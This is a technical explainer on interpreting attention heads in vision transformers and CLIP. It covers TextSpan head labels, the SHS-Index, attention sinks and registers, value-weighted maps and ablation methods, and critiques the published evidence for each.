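Gandelsman and colleagues label heads in CLIP by their output. CLIP multiplies the final CLS token by a matrix P to get the image vector. Since the final CLS token is a running total, the image vector is also a sum:

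image vector = z₀·P + Σ_l a_l·P + Σ_l m_l·P

Here z₀ is the CLS token's starting value, a_l is what the attention step of layer l adds to it, and m_l is what that layer's MLP adds. The per-head sum from the first section, multiplied by P, splits the attention terms further by head h and attended token j:

c_(l,h,j) = A_(CLS,j)^(l,h) · x_j · W_V^(l,h) · W_O^(l,h) · P

Adding these vectors over j gives the head's contribution to the image vector. The formula leaves out CLIP's normalisation of the final CLS token. Gandelsman and colleagues account for it by taking the mean and standard deviation from the image in question and absorbing the scaling into P.

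Each head's contribution is a vector in the same space as the caption vectors. Its dot product with the vector for "a photo of food", for example, measures how far the head moves the image's representation towards or away from that description.

#### Why only the last four layers

To find out which parts of the sum matter, the researchers replaced contributions with their averages over the ImageNet validation set and measured how much accuracy fell. Replacing all the MLP contributions lowered the accuracy of ViT-L/14 from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing the attention contributions of every layer except the last four also had little effect, but replacing those of the last four reduced accuracy drastically. The researchers therefore labelled only the 64 heads in that model's last four layers.

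This test replaces only what a layer adds directly to the image vector. Later layers still receive the layer's original output, so the test can easily give the impression that CLIP barely uses its early layers, even if later layers depend on them.

Suppose the image vector is a single number. An early head E writes a 1 into a slot of the CLS token that P discards. A later head L reads that slot, doubles the number and writes 2 into a slot that P keeps. E's direct contribution is 0 and L's is 2. Replacing E's direct contribution doesn't change the image vector, because the calculation keeps L's output of 2. But if we remove E and run the network again, L reads 0 and writes 0, so the image vector loses all its information.

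A text label for head E would therefore give no information about its role. The problem is smaller for heads in the last four layers but remains, because a head in the first of those layers can also affect the heads in the other three.

#### Choosing the descriptions

The labelling algorithm, TextSpan, starts from 3,498 image descriptions that ChatGPT generated. For each head, it works as follows:

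1. Compute the head's contribution for many images and the text vector of every description, keeping only the part of each text vector that the head's outputs can express.
2. Take the dot product of each description with each contribution, and pick the description whose dot products vary most across images.
3. Remove that description's direction from all the contributions and from the remaining descriptions.
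4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list has the required length, which in the experiments was between 10 and 60 descriptions.

Step 3 stops the list from filling up with synonyms. Suppose a head's contributions to four images are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the pool contains three descriptions.

| Description | Text vector | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
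| Red | (1, 0) | 4.50 | already chosen |
| Crimson | (0.8, 0.6) | 3.06 | 0.18 |
| Round | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

TextSpan picks "red" first, which accounts for 90% of the head's total variance of 5. It then removes that direction, and with it most of the variance that "crimson" explains, so it picks "round" second. A simple ranking would have put "crimson" second. Calling this a colour head would be mostly right but would miss the part of its output that encodes shape.

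TextSpan returns a list of descriptions for every head, including heads with no clear role, so a list alone isn't evidence that the head is specialised. As a check, Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each head's contribution that lies along its 60 descriptions and replaced all other contributions with averages. Accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the full model.

They present this as a large reduction because each contribution has 768 numbers. But a head in this model has an internal width of 64, so its output can vary in only about 64 directions, and 60 well-chosen directions of any kind would keep most of it. The comparison with random directions is better evidence, since the text descriptions gave higher accuracy at every list length. That result supports the list as a whole, but not the role names, which come from a reading of its top few descriptions.

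#### What the labels look like

Many heads' lists of top descriptions centre on one property. The top five for head 8 of layer 22 all describe photographs of single letters. Other heads' lists are about shapes, numbers of objects, seasons or places. Gandelsman and colleagues checked the descriptions visually by retrieving the images whose contributions best matched each head's top description, and the images generally fitted the descriptions.

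Several heads can share a property. The top five for each of heads 0 and 9 in layer 21 and heads 10 and 11 in layer 22 (counting from 0) are all colours or tones, so calling any one of these heads "the colour head" would be misleading.

The candidate descriptions also affect which labels can appear. After seeing the first results, the researchers asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of the patterns they had found, such as colours and letters. The additions allow finer descriptions of heads with those patterns, but also give colours and letters more chances to be selected in a round.

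Anyone reusing a head's label should recompute it first. The main text of "Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition" identifies the texture head as head 12 of layer 23, but the appendix lists the same five descriptions under head 0 of layer 22.

#### The test on misleading backgrounds

A label for a head's role is more convincing if it predicts what happens when we remove the head. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of images showing waterbirds and landbirds against water or land backgrounds. Models often use the background as a shortcut and misclassify landbirds shown against water.

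The researchers read the lists, marked the heads that seemed to encode geographic location or type of place, and replaced their direct contributions with averages. For comparison, they did the same with ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result. The table gives the percentage accuracy for the worst-performing combination of bird and background.

| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
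| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Ten random heads, best of five trials | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Location heads | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

Removing the location heads gave higher accuracy than removing random heads in all three models, even though the random result was the best of five. In ViT-L/14, however, removing random heads raised accuracy by up to 10 points, so the labels may not account for the whole 25.2-point gain from removing the location heads.

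The results for each combination of bird and background support the label more directly. In ViT-L/14, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% for landbirds on water and from 66.2% to 77.8% for waterbirds on land, where the background misleads. For waterbirds on water, where the background helps, accuracy fell slightly, from 93.1% to 92.1%. We would expect this pattern if the removed heads encoded the background. Losing that information can reduce accuracy considerably, as in ViT-H/14, where accuracy for waterbirds on water dropped from 69.8% to 62.3%.

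#### Contributions as maps

The same sum can show where in the image a contribution came from. Adding c over layers and heads, but not over tokens, gives one vector per patch, and the dot product of each vector with the embedding of a class description gives a map. On 4,276 ImageNet images with labelled object outlines, these maps reached a mean IoU of 54.50, against 43.83 for raw attention and 40.64 for rollout. The comparison is uneven because only the contribution maps use the class name, but it still shows that an analyst with access to the value and output weights can get more from CLIP than its attention maps provide.

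### Heads with several roles

Many heads don't have a single clear role. For head 4 of layer 21, the top descriptions that Gandelsman and colleagues found are about dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls. They offer three explanations for such lists: the head may have no coherent role, the pool of candidate descriptions may lack the right one, or the role may appear only when we combine the head with others.

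Adding descriptions to the pool would test whether the right one was missing. A shared role is harder to rule out, because doing so requires testing groups of heads. Suppose one head writes brightness plus redness into a slot, and another writes brightness minus redness into the same slot. Each head on its own appears to mix two properties, but their sum is twice the brightness, so together they have one clear role.

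A head can also do different things for different queries. In one of the offset-attending heads that Li and colleagues examined, each patch attends to the patch below it. The 14 patches in the bottom row have none below them, so they attend to the CLS token. The description "attends one patch down" is therefore correct for 182 of the 196 patches.

A query receives information from the tokens it attends to, so in this head the bottom row receives information from the CLS token, and every other patch receives it from the patch below. Li and colleagues suggest the reverse, that the head passes information down the rows and into the CLS token. That mistake is easy to make when arrows are drawn from query to key.

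### Scores against labelled objects

A numerical score can cover every head and avoids the need to interpret maps by eye. He and colleagues propose one that measures how well a head separates the foreground of a photograph from its background. They label each patch as foreground or background from COCO's object outlines, leaving out patches on the boundary, and compute r(j), the total attention that each patch receives. The head's AUROC for one image is

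AUROC = Pr(r(j⁺) > r(j⁻)) + ½ · Pr(r(j⁺) = r(j⁻))

where j⁺ is a random foreground patch and j⁻ a random background patch. For example, if two foreground patches receive 5 and 2, and three background patches receive 4, 1 and 1, the foreground patch wins five of the six possible pairs. The AUROC is then 0.83.

A head that favours the background has an AUROC below 0.5. To treat both preferences as specialisation, the score takes whichever direction is stronger:

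score = max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC)

A model's SHS-Index (for "semantic head specialization") is its average score over all images, layers and heads. The index was 0.606 for the ViT that He and colleagues trained with full attention in every layer, and 0.577 for the matching model with windowed attention in 28 of its 32 layers. They conclude that heads specialise more under full attention.

In this index, "specialisation" refers only to where heads attend. A value of 0.606 is modest, since it means the favoured side wins about 61% of the pairs on average, a far weaker division than the example maps suggest.

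#### The chance value is above 0.5

Taking the larger of the two values means that a head with no preference will usually score above 0.5. If all patches are independent, the standard deviation of the AUROC is

SD = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₂))

With 50 foreground and 146 background patches, the standard deviation is 0.047. A normally distributed value lies 0.80 standard deviations from its mean on average, so the expected score is 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.047, or about 0.54.

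Neighbouring patches aren't independent, because they tend to look alike and receive similar attention. If each block of 2 × 2 patches shared one value, the image would contain about 12 foreground and 37 background values. The chance score would then be about 0.58, the same as the windowed model's index.

The windowed model's heads may still have a preference, because the true chance value depends on the resolution, the shape of the objects and the smoothness of the maps. On a 32 × 32 grid with the same proportions, for example, independent patches would give only 0.52. Scoring each map against the object in a different photograph, the control described earlier for IoU, would give a realistic chance value for each model.

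#### Windows limit the score

Full and windowed attention are also hard to compare because the average attention a patch receives is the same in every window. Each query's attention weights sum to 1, so in a window of 64 patches, the 64 queries give each patch an average of exactly 1. An object that fills one window therefore can't receive more attention than background that fills another.

Suppose an image has eight patches, four of an object in one window and four of background in another, and a head gives every object patch a much higher attention score than every background patch. With full attention, all eight queries attend to the object, so each object patch receives a total attention of about 2, each background patch receives almost 0, and the AUROC is 1. If we restrict the same head to the two windows, the patches within each window have equal scores, so every patch receives exactly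 1 and the AUROC drops to 0.5, although the query and key weights haven't changed.

Some of the gap between 0.606 and 0.577 may therefore come from how the index counts attention. When He and colleagues replaced the separate windows with overlapping ones, the index rose to 0.588. They attribute the increase to information moving between regions, but overlapping windows also loosen the arithmetic limit. Comparing the heads' scores before softmax could separate these effects.

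#### Stability across images

The score for each image is the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a head that favours the foreground in some images and the background in others can score as well as a consistent one. A head with an AUROC of 0.7 on half the images and 0.3 on the rest has an average score of 0.7, the same as a head with an AUROC of 0.7 on every image. Averaging the AUROC over images before taking the maximum would give the first head 0.5.

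He and colleagues report that heads keep the same preference across all the images they analysed, but the evidence in their appendix is weaker than that. It includes heat maps for four photographs besides the one in the main text and, for each model, the percentage of heads that favour the foreground in a majority of images. This percentage counts a head that favours the foreground in 51 of 100 images the same as one that does so in all 100. Reporting how often each head shows the same preference would settle the question.

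In the middle layers, 78.1% of heads in the full-attention model favoured objects, compared with 72.9% in the windowed model. The average AUROC before taking the maximum was also higher, at 0.574 against 0.534. So part of the difference between the models is that most heads in the full-attention model share a stronger tendency to favour objects. The index can't distinguish this from a division of labour between heads. A model in which every head had an AUROC of 0.7 would score well above 0.606, even though its heads didn't differ.

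#### Sixteen published encoders

The researchers also applied the index to 16 published image encoders and vision-language models. The 11 with full attention scored between 0.610 and 0.648, and the five with windowed attention scored between 0.584 and 0.586.

The five windowed models amount to little more than one design. Four are versions of Qwen2.5-VL that use the same ViT with different language models, and the fifth, MiMo-VL-7B, has a ViT of the same dimensions. The full-attention models are more diverse, with roughly five independent families by the researchers' count.

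The windowed model also had a lower index than the full-attention model on PASCAL VOC, OpenImages and a set of charts. Both models had a higher index on the charts than on photographs. In the charts, anything darker than a certain grey, such as lines and text, counted as foreground, so a head that responds only to contrast could score highly without recognising objects.

#### The correlation with performance

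At training step 8,000, He and colleagues found a correlation of 0.858 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.98) between the index and average performance on 22 image and video tasks, across eight of their own configurations. At step 10,000, the correlation was 0.66 (p = 0.077), though some of those results predate a correction to one benchmark. All eight models used one random seed.

Attention distance predicts performance about as well. For the same eight models, calculations from the published numbers give these correlations with the 22-task average:

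| Measure | Ordinary correlation | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHS-Index | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Attention distance in the layers that differ | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The index does better on one type of correlation and attention distance does better on the other, so eight models aren't enough to tell whether separating foreground from background matters beyond attending further away.

Individual heads with high scores weren't more important either. Removing the eight highest-scoring heads from the full-attention model lowered average performance by 1.25 points, compared with 1.07 points for the eight lowest-scoring heads.

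The full-attention model's index also fell during training, from 0.627 at step 2,000 to 0.606 at step 8,000, even though its average on the 20 image tasks rose from 21.48 to 40.92. He and colleagues say that the index isn't meant to predict performance within a training run. An analyst therefore can't conclude from a higher value that one checkpoint of a model has more useful heads than another.

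## Tokens that absorb attention and distort the maps

In many ViTs, a few tokens, called attention sinks, receive most of the attention regardless of what they represent. They can dominate a map, and they affect some layers and heads much more than others. Attention distance, entropy and the SHS-Index don't account for sinks, because all three are based on the assumption that a patch receives attention for its content or position.

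### Why attention has to go somewhere

Softmax forces a head to distribute all its attention even when no key matches the query well. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies and describes a common explanation for sinks, which is that the excess attention collects on a few tokens.

A head that spreads its attention evenly still adds the average of all value vectors to the query's token. To add almost nothing, it can attend to a token whose value vector is close to zero.

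A token needs only a moderate advantage to become a sink. Among 197 tokens, one whose score is 6.7 higher than all the others receives 80% of the weight (calculated here). To receive that much weight from most queries, the token needs a key that matches something those queries share. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows that either a strong mode of W_Q·W_Kᵀ or a token with very large entries in the right direction can produce this match. Normalisation before the attention step removes a token's length, but a token dominated by the same few huge entries still points in nearly the same direction in every image.

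### From bright spots to register neurons

In 2023, Darcet and colleagues linked bright spots in ViT attention maps to patch tokens with unusually large norms (vector lengths), mostly from plain background. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiments and summarises the original explanation as large models reusing tokens from redundant regions to store information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues therefore trained models with register tokens, extra inputs that carry no image content, and the spots disappeared from the patches.

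*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid et al., 2025) traced the large norms to a few MLP neurons. In an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the norms jumped after the MLP of layer 6 (counting from 0), and the CLS token then attended strongly to individual patches. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer were consistently very active on the outlier patches.

To test whether such neurons determine where the spots appear, they selected ten from layers 0 to 5. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The large norm and the attention moved to that patch. Random neurons had no such effect, even when they received the same high activations.

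The same method can move the spots out of the image. Jiang and colleagues added one untrained token, initially all zeros, and shifted the large activations to it. This cleaned up the maps and left classification accuracy essentially unchanged. Deleting the activations instead made zero-shot ImageNet accuracy drop by about 20%, so the model depends on having them somewhere, but not in any particular patch.

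A sink patch also loses much of its own content. Jiang and colleagues tested CLIP on photographs with a misleading word written on the object, and it chose the word's label 50.5% of the time. Moving the outliers onto the text reduced this to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the text. A bright spot on a patch is therefore poor evidence that the model is using what that patch shows.

### Bright spots without large norms

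Baxevanakis and colleagues found prominent spots in DINOv2-L's attention maps, but a map of the token norms was much cleaner. They therefore distinguish high-attention tokens from high-norm tokens, which Darcet and colleagues had treated as the same.

The difference may arise because they measured the norms at the output of the final layer. Jiang and colleagues found that large norms in DINOv2-L appear at layer 17 and fall again in the last layer, 23. Layer 23 computes attention from the tokens that enter it, so the bright tokens may still have had large norms at that point. To compare an attention map with norms, an analyst should measure the norms at the input to the same layer.

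Model size does not reliably predict whether a model has this problem. Baxevanakis and colleagues found large-norm tokens in small models such as OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-S, but not in DINO or DINOv2-B. For several later tests, they define outliers as the 2% of tokens with the largest norms. By this definition, every model has outliers, so a histogram of the norms is needed to show whether they form a separate group.

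### What counts as a sink

Fesser and colleagues call token s an ε-sink for a set of queries if

A_is ≥ 1 − ε for every query i in the set

With ε = 0.2, every query must give the token at least 80% of its attention. The definition does not depend on what the token contains. By contrast, Su and colleagues reserve the term for uninformative tokens, which assumes that tokens that absorb attention carry no useful information, a claim researchers still dispute.

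Su and colleagues also give a rule that flags a token if its total incoming attention exceeds the average by some factor, for example 1,000. No token in a standard ViT with 197 tokens can reach that threshold, because the average total is exactly 1 and the maximum is 197.

Fesser and colleagues studied ViT-L models they had trained themselves, and counted a sink whenever at least 90% of a head's queries gave at least half their attention to the same token. They checked the 16 heads in each of layers 1 to 23, counting from 0, on 1,984 photographs. They then divided the length of the sink's value vector by the average length for the head's other tokens. They called the sink "NOP-like" (from "no operation") if this ratio was at most 0.2, and "broadcast-like" if it was at least 0.5.

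The counts depend heavily on this rule:

| Model and type of sink | 90% of queries give at least half | All queries give at least half | All queries give at least 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, NOP-like | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Standard, broadcast-like | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| With gates, NOP-like | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With gates, broadcast-like | 3.80 | 1.56 | 1.05 |

The numbers are sinks per image. Gates let the model scale down the attention output directly, so a head can do nothing without using a sink. NOP-like sinks disappear in the gated model, which supports the softmax explanation, but the drop is clear only under the relaxed rule, and each row comes from a single trained model. The gated model also had far more broadcast-like sinks, so gates don't remove sinks in general. Fesser and colleagues give this counting rule for their own models but not for their DINOv2,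 EVA and CLIP figures, so sink frequencies shouldn't be compared between the two groups.

### Sinks that write nothing and sinks that broadcast

Two heads can have the same bright column in their attention matrices and do different things. Fesser and colleagues showed this by training small transformers on artificial tasks. In one task, the attention step had to leave some tokens unchanged. These tokens gave 99.3% of their attention to a dedicated sink, compared with 1.2% for the tokens that had to change. The sink's transformed value vector was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary one, so attending to it normally added almost nothing. Replacing it with an ordinary vector raised the error from 0.019 to 0.500, which shows that attention to the sink could still transmit information.

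In the other task, the model had to add information from one selected token to all the others. Most attention again went to one token, but its value vector had a normal length. The matrix U of vectors that the attention step adds, one row per token, then has a low stable rank:

stable rank = ‖U‖_F² / ‖U‖₂²

The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. If all tokens receive the same vector, the stable rank is 1. If half the tokens receive one vector and the other half receive a perpendicular vector of the same length, the stable rank is 2.

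Both kinds of sink appear in DINOv2-G. NOP-like sinks, which have very short value vectors, are concentrated in the early and middle layers, while broadcast-like sinks, which have ordinary value vectors and a stable rank near 1, are concentrated deeper. Interventions in pretrained ViTs support the distinction, since setting a NOP-like sink's value to zero barely changed the final patch tokens, but doing the same to a broadcast-like sink changed them substantially.

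Replacing a broadcast-like sink's value with the one from another image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value. In the tested heads, the broadcast vector is therefore largely the same for every image, more like a fixed offset than a description of the scene.

### The handover from CLS to patches

For each image, Fesser and colleagues recorded which token received the most attention in each layer. In DINOv2-L, DINOv2-G, OpenCLIP-L, EVA Giant and OpenAI's CLIP-L, the main sink was the CLS token in early layers and patch tokens in later ones. The change was clearer in EVA than in OpenAI's CLIP. The shift from CLS to patches fits the finding that large-norm patches don't exist until a particular MLP creates them, whereas the CLS token is available from the start.

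The handover from CLS to patch sinks can create a false trend in attention distance with depth, because the measure excludes the CLS token but includes patch sinks. Suppose a head in an early layer gives 80% of its attention to the CLS token and spreads the rest evenly over a 14 × 14 grid. Its attention distance is 7.28 patch widths. If a late head gives that 80% to a single patch instead, its distance is 9.5 for a corner patch and 5.8 for a central one (calculated here). The late head can therefore appear to attend farther or nearer than the early one, depending on where the plain background, and so the sink, lies.

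Attention sinks persist in models with registers, but outside the image grid. In DINOv2-G with four registers, the registers take nearly all the attention that would otherwise go to CLS and patch sinks. Both kinds of sink remain among the registers, where most have short value vectors and a smaller group broadcasts.

### Do sink tokens carry information about the image?

One way to test this is to train a linear classifier on a single token. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent, taken from Jiang and colleagues for DINOv2-L and from Baxevanakis and colleagues for the other models. The two groups trained their classifiers differently, so the columns are not comparable.

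| Token | DINOv2-L | DINOv2-G | OpenCLIP-B | DeiT3-M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLS | 85.6 | 81.6 | 75.8 | 81.1 |
| Ordinary patch | 73.3 | 50.0 | 59.2 | 69.2 |
| Large-norm patch | 84.5 | 68.3 | 69.5 | 79.0 |

In all four models, the large-norm patch contained more information about the image's class than an ordinary patch did. In DINOv2-S, which has no clear outliers, the difference was only 1.4 points.

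Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* that registers hold image-level information. They found a moderate correlation between register features and smooth, large-scale structure in the image. The correlation is weaker evidence because they calculated the register's frequencies across its feature dimensions, which have no spatial order.

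In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion. They averaged CLIP's large-norm tokens within each of 1,000 images, and the cosine similarity between these averages was above 0.99. When they removed these tokens from the input to the language model in LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about images, the average benchmark score went from 52.7 to 52.8.

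Neither result rules out image-level information in the sink tokens. Suppose each sink token consists of a shared part of length 10 and an image-specific part of length 1, with the specific parts at right angles to the shared part and to each other. The cosine between the sink tokens of two images is then 100/101, or about 0.99, yet a linear classifier can ignore the shared part and use the rest. Subtracting the average sink token before calculating the cosine would test this. Removing the tokens might also do no harm because other tokens hold the same information. Baxevanakis and colleagues likewise found no clear improvement in classification when they added registers to the CLS token and the patch average.

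The classifiers show that several models' sink tokens contain image-level information, but the interventions on broadcast-like sinks suggest that the tested heads mostly pass on a vector that hardly depends on the image. These findings are compatible because a head doesn't have to use all the information in a token. So a head that attends to a sink isn't necessarily collecting a summary of the scene.

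### How sinks affect the choice of layers and heads

The usual choice of the last layer is risky in a model with patch sinks. In DINOv2-L, spots appear in plain regions from around layer 18, which can make it seem that late layers don't respond to objects. When Jiang and colleagues moved the sinks to an extra token, the late maps showed the main objects. Moving the sinks also changed the features. On VOC07, LOST's share of correct boxes rose from 32.2% to 53.8% for DINOv2, but only from 30.8% to 30.9% for OpenCLIP.

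Cleaner maps are not always more accurate. The average last-layer CLS map of DINOv2 had a mean IoU of 38.3 with labelled objects, compared with 33.9 for the version with trained registers. However, the version with registers had higher pixel accuracy, at 91.4% compared with 87.6%.

Sinks are also specific to certain heads. Fesser and colleagues found that some heads in DINOv2-L had a sink in nearly 80% of images, while others never did. If a head has a sink in 80% of images, there is a 26% chance that six random photographs will all show it. An analyst could then call the head inactive without seeing what it does in the other images. Averaging over heads doesn't remove the distortion. If one head out of 16 gives 80% of its attention to a patch, it adds 5 percentage points to that patch's share of the mean map, about ten times the share the patch would have under uniform attention.

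The way an analyst draws the map can change the apparent role of a head. Take the head that gives 80% of its attention to the CLS token and spreads the rest over 196 patches:

- On a fixed colour scale, the patch map is almost black, because each patch receives about 0.1%, and the head looks inactive.
- The entropy of the full row is 1.56 nats, equivalent to about 5 tokens, so the head looks highly focused.
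- Without the CLS column and with the other weights rescaled, the effective number is 196 patches, so the head looks completely unselective.

Dropping register columns has the same effect. If a head gives 90% of its attention to registers, a patch that receives 2% of the total appears to receive 20% in the rescaled map. Comparing a model with registers to one without is especially misleading, because the analyst removes the sinks from one map and leaves them in the other.

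### Value-weighted attention

Value-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head would take from that token:

c_ij = A_ij · ‖x_j·W_V·W_O‖

share_ij = c_ij / Σ_k c_ik

This is the measure that Kobayashi and colleagues used to show how little BERT's separator token contributes. Suppose a CLS query in a photograph of a bird gives most of its attention to a patch of sky:

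| Token | Attention | Length of transformed value | Product | Value-weighted share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch of sky | 80% | 0.1 | 0.08 | 21% |
| Bird's head | 10% | 2.0 | 0.20 | 53% |
| Ten other patches, 1% each | 10% | 1.0 each | 0.10 | 26% |

The sky receives eight times as much attention as the bird's head but contributes less than half as much to the output, because its transformed value vector is one-twentieth as long. In a raw attention map, the attention head would appear to focus on the sky, although most of its output comes from the bird.

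A sink with a short value vector isn't always negligible. The cutoff for NOP-like sinks is a ratio of 0.2, and a token at that cutoff with 80% of the attention contributes 0.16, more than the 0.10 from an ordinary token with 10%.

Hong and colleagues define a related quantity, "write mass", which uses the squared length of the value vector. In the example, squaring would cut the sky's share to 2% and raise that of the bird's head to 79%. Their formula also uses the value vector before it is multiplied by W_O, which can lengthen or shorten it. If the model has a value bias, the calculation should include it, because the rest of a sink's value vector can cancel the bias, so that the sink writes nothing.

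Value-weighted maps still show broadcast sinks, and should, because the head writes a vector when it attends to them. But the vector's length alone can't show whether it depends on the image or cancels against another vector.

### Checks before interpreting a map

1. Plot the median and maximum patch norm at the input to every layer, over a few hundred images. A sudden jump shows where large-norm tokens first appear. The final output alone isn't enough, as DINOv2-L shows. Bright spots in the attention need a separate check, because they can occur without large norms.

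2. For every head under study, report the share of attention that goes to the CLS token, to the registers and to the single most-attended patch, before dropping any columns. Use the same queries as in the map. If most of the attention is outside the image grid, state in the caption how much of it the map shows.

3. Put the raw and value-weighted maps side by side, for the same image and query and with the same treatment of CLS and register columns. If a bright spot fades, the head takes little from that token. If it stays, compare the token's transformed value across images. A nearly constant vector points to a broadcast sink, while one that changes with the image could carry content.

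## Testing whether a selected head matters

A head can have a clear attention map and a plausible label even if the model would give the same answers without it. Researchers test whether a head matters by changing its output, running the rest of the network again and comparing the results. The result depends on what they replace the head's output with, which other heads they leave running and how they measure performance.

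### The dispute over attention as explanation

The case for such interventions comes partly from a debate about language models. In 2019, Jain and Wallace and, separately, Serrano and Smith challenged the idea that attention weights show what a prediction depends on, and Jain and Wallace concluded that attention is not an explanation. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, their work showed that attention patterns could change dramatically without changing the prediction, and that tokens with high attention weren't always causally important.

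Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that a prediction can have more than one explanation, so finding a second set of attention weights that gives the same answer doesn't rule out the first. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each input, whereas a model computes its attention weights from trained parameters.

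A head can matter even when its particular attention pattern doesn't. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to one patch and 10% to another, and the transformed value of both patches is 1. The head outputs 1, and it still outputs 1 if we swap the weights, so the swap doesn't affect the prediction. But if a later layer depends on that output, removing the head changes the prediction.

Changing the weights and replacing a head's output therefore test different things. Replacing the output is the right test of whether the model depends on the head, but it doesn't show which patches the head used.

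### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

There are three common ways to replace a head's output:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many images, sometimes averaged over token positions as well.
- Resampled ablation uses the head's output for a different image.

Some researchers instead invert the sign of the output, which is a stronger change than removing it.

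Suppose a model classifies photographs, half of dogs and half of cats. It adds up what its heads write into one slot and answers "dog" if the total is positive, "cat" if it is negative, and guesses if it is zero. The table describes three versions of this model and gives our calculation of each one's accuracy after we change one head. All three are 100% accurate before the change.

| What the head writes | Zero | Mean | Resampled | Sign inverted |
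| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 for every image, which a later layer subtracts again, while another head writes 1 for dogs and −1 for cats | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, as does a second head | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with no second head | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

In the first row, the head contains no information about the image, but zero ablation makes it look essential because the later layer still subtracts 10. This could easily happen in a real ViT because some heads add the same vector to the CLS token for every image, as head 9 of layer 0 does in the model Li and colleagues studied. Broadcast-like sinks can have a similar effect.

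In the second row, the model doesn't need the head, but resampling lowers accuracy to 75%. Half of the replacement outputs come from the other class and cancel the second head's correct signal, so the model's accuracy in those cases is at chance. Part of the loss comes from the false information that resampling adds.

Mean ablation adds no such false signal in this model, but it can give later layers a value the head never produces. If a head writes 0 for half the images and 10 for the rest, mean ablation replaces both with 5. A later neuron that responds only to values around 5 would then fire for every image, although it fired for none before. The effect of ablation also depends on which average is used. If a head encodes which patches lie near the edge, averaging over images separately at each position keeps that information, while averaging over positions as well removes it.

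Results that matter are worth repeating with a second method. For example, a head that looks important under zero ablation but not under mean ablation probably supplies a roughly constant vector.

### Two heads that do the same job

Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of images, and heads A and B each add 1 to the same slot when an image contains fur. The next layer only checks whether the total exceeds 0.5. Removing only A or only B still leaves a 1 in the slot, so accuracy stays at 80%. If we remove both, accuracy drops to 60%.

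Suppose removing head A or head B alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the score by 20 points. Testing heads one at a time gives A and B an importance of 0, the same as heads that do nothing, so an analyst who removes every head with an importance of 0 would lose 20 points. Removing heads in sequence assigns 0 to whichever of the two is removed first and 20 to the other. Averaging over both orders gives each head 10.

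The result for A alone correctly shows that A is unnecessary as long as B is present. An ablation supports a claim about one head under one replacement, on one task, with particular other heads in place. That is much narrower than the claim that the model uses A to detect fur.

#### Redundancy and self-repair in language models

Michel et al. (2019) and Voita et al. (2019) removed most attention heads from language models without catastrophic losses in performance. Voita et al. also linked some of the heads that mattered to recognisable functions, such as tracking position or syntax. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes this as a tension between specialisation and redundancy, but a head can be both specialised and redundant. A and B above both specialise in fur, and one of them is redundant.

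McGrath and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated an attention layer in a language model, another layer compensated for part of the effect. This differs from ordinary redundancy because the second layer changes its behaviour after the ablation. In our example, B would normally write 0 and would start writing 1 only after we removed A.

Removing head A doesn't lower accuracy under either redundancy or self-repair, so an analyst can't distinguish them by accuracy alone but can compare head B's output before and after the removal. If B's output was 1 both times, the heads were redundant. If it rose from 0 to 1, the model repaired itself. The analyst should run the same check in a ViT before attributing a missing effect to self-repair.

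### One head at a time in vision models

Li and colleagues removed heads one at a time from their ViT. They acknowledge that this gave a misleading impression of which heads mattered for one photograph, because they hadn't considered how the heads depend on each other. The single-head results described earlier, such as the drop in the probability of "macaw", are still evidence that those heads affected the predictions. But a head whose removal had no effect in that study may have had a duplicate.

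Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *CIGMA*, also score heads one at a time, but they want to find heads that make a model rely on the background of an image. They replace the background with the image's average colour and measure how much the model's predicted probabilities change. They call this the background information gain, or BIG. They then zero one head and measure it again:

score(h) = average over images of (BIG − BIG without head h)

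A high score means that removing the head makes the prediction depend less on the background. The scores are calculated on 40% of the correctly classified training images, and the 16 highest-scoring heads are then removed together.

A head can score highly as a source of background bias because the model needs it for everything. If zeroing the head damages the model so badly that it gives the same probabilities for every image, BIG without the head is 0 and the score is at its maximum. An analyst can detect this by also measuring the effect of hiding the foreground, which would also be 0.

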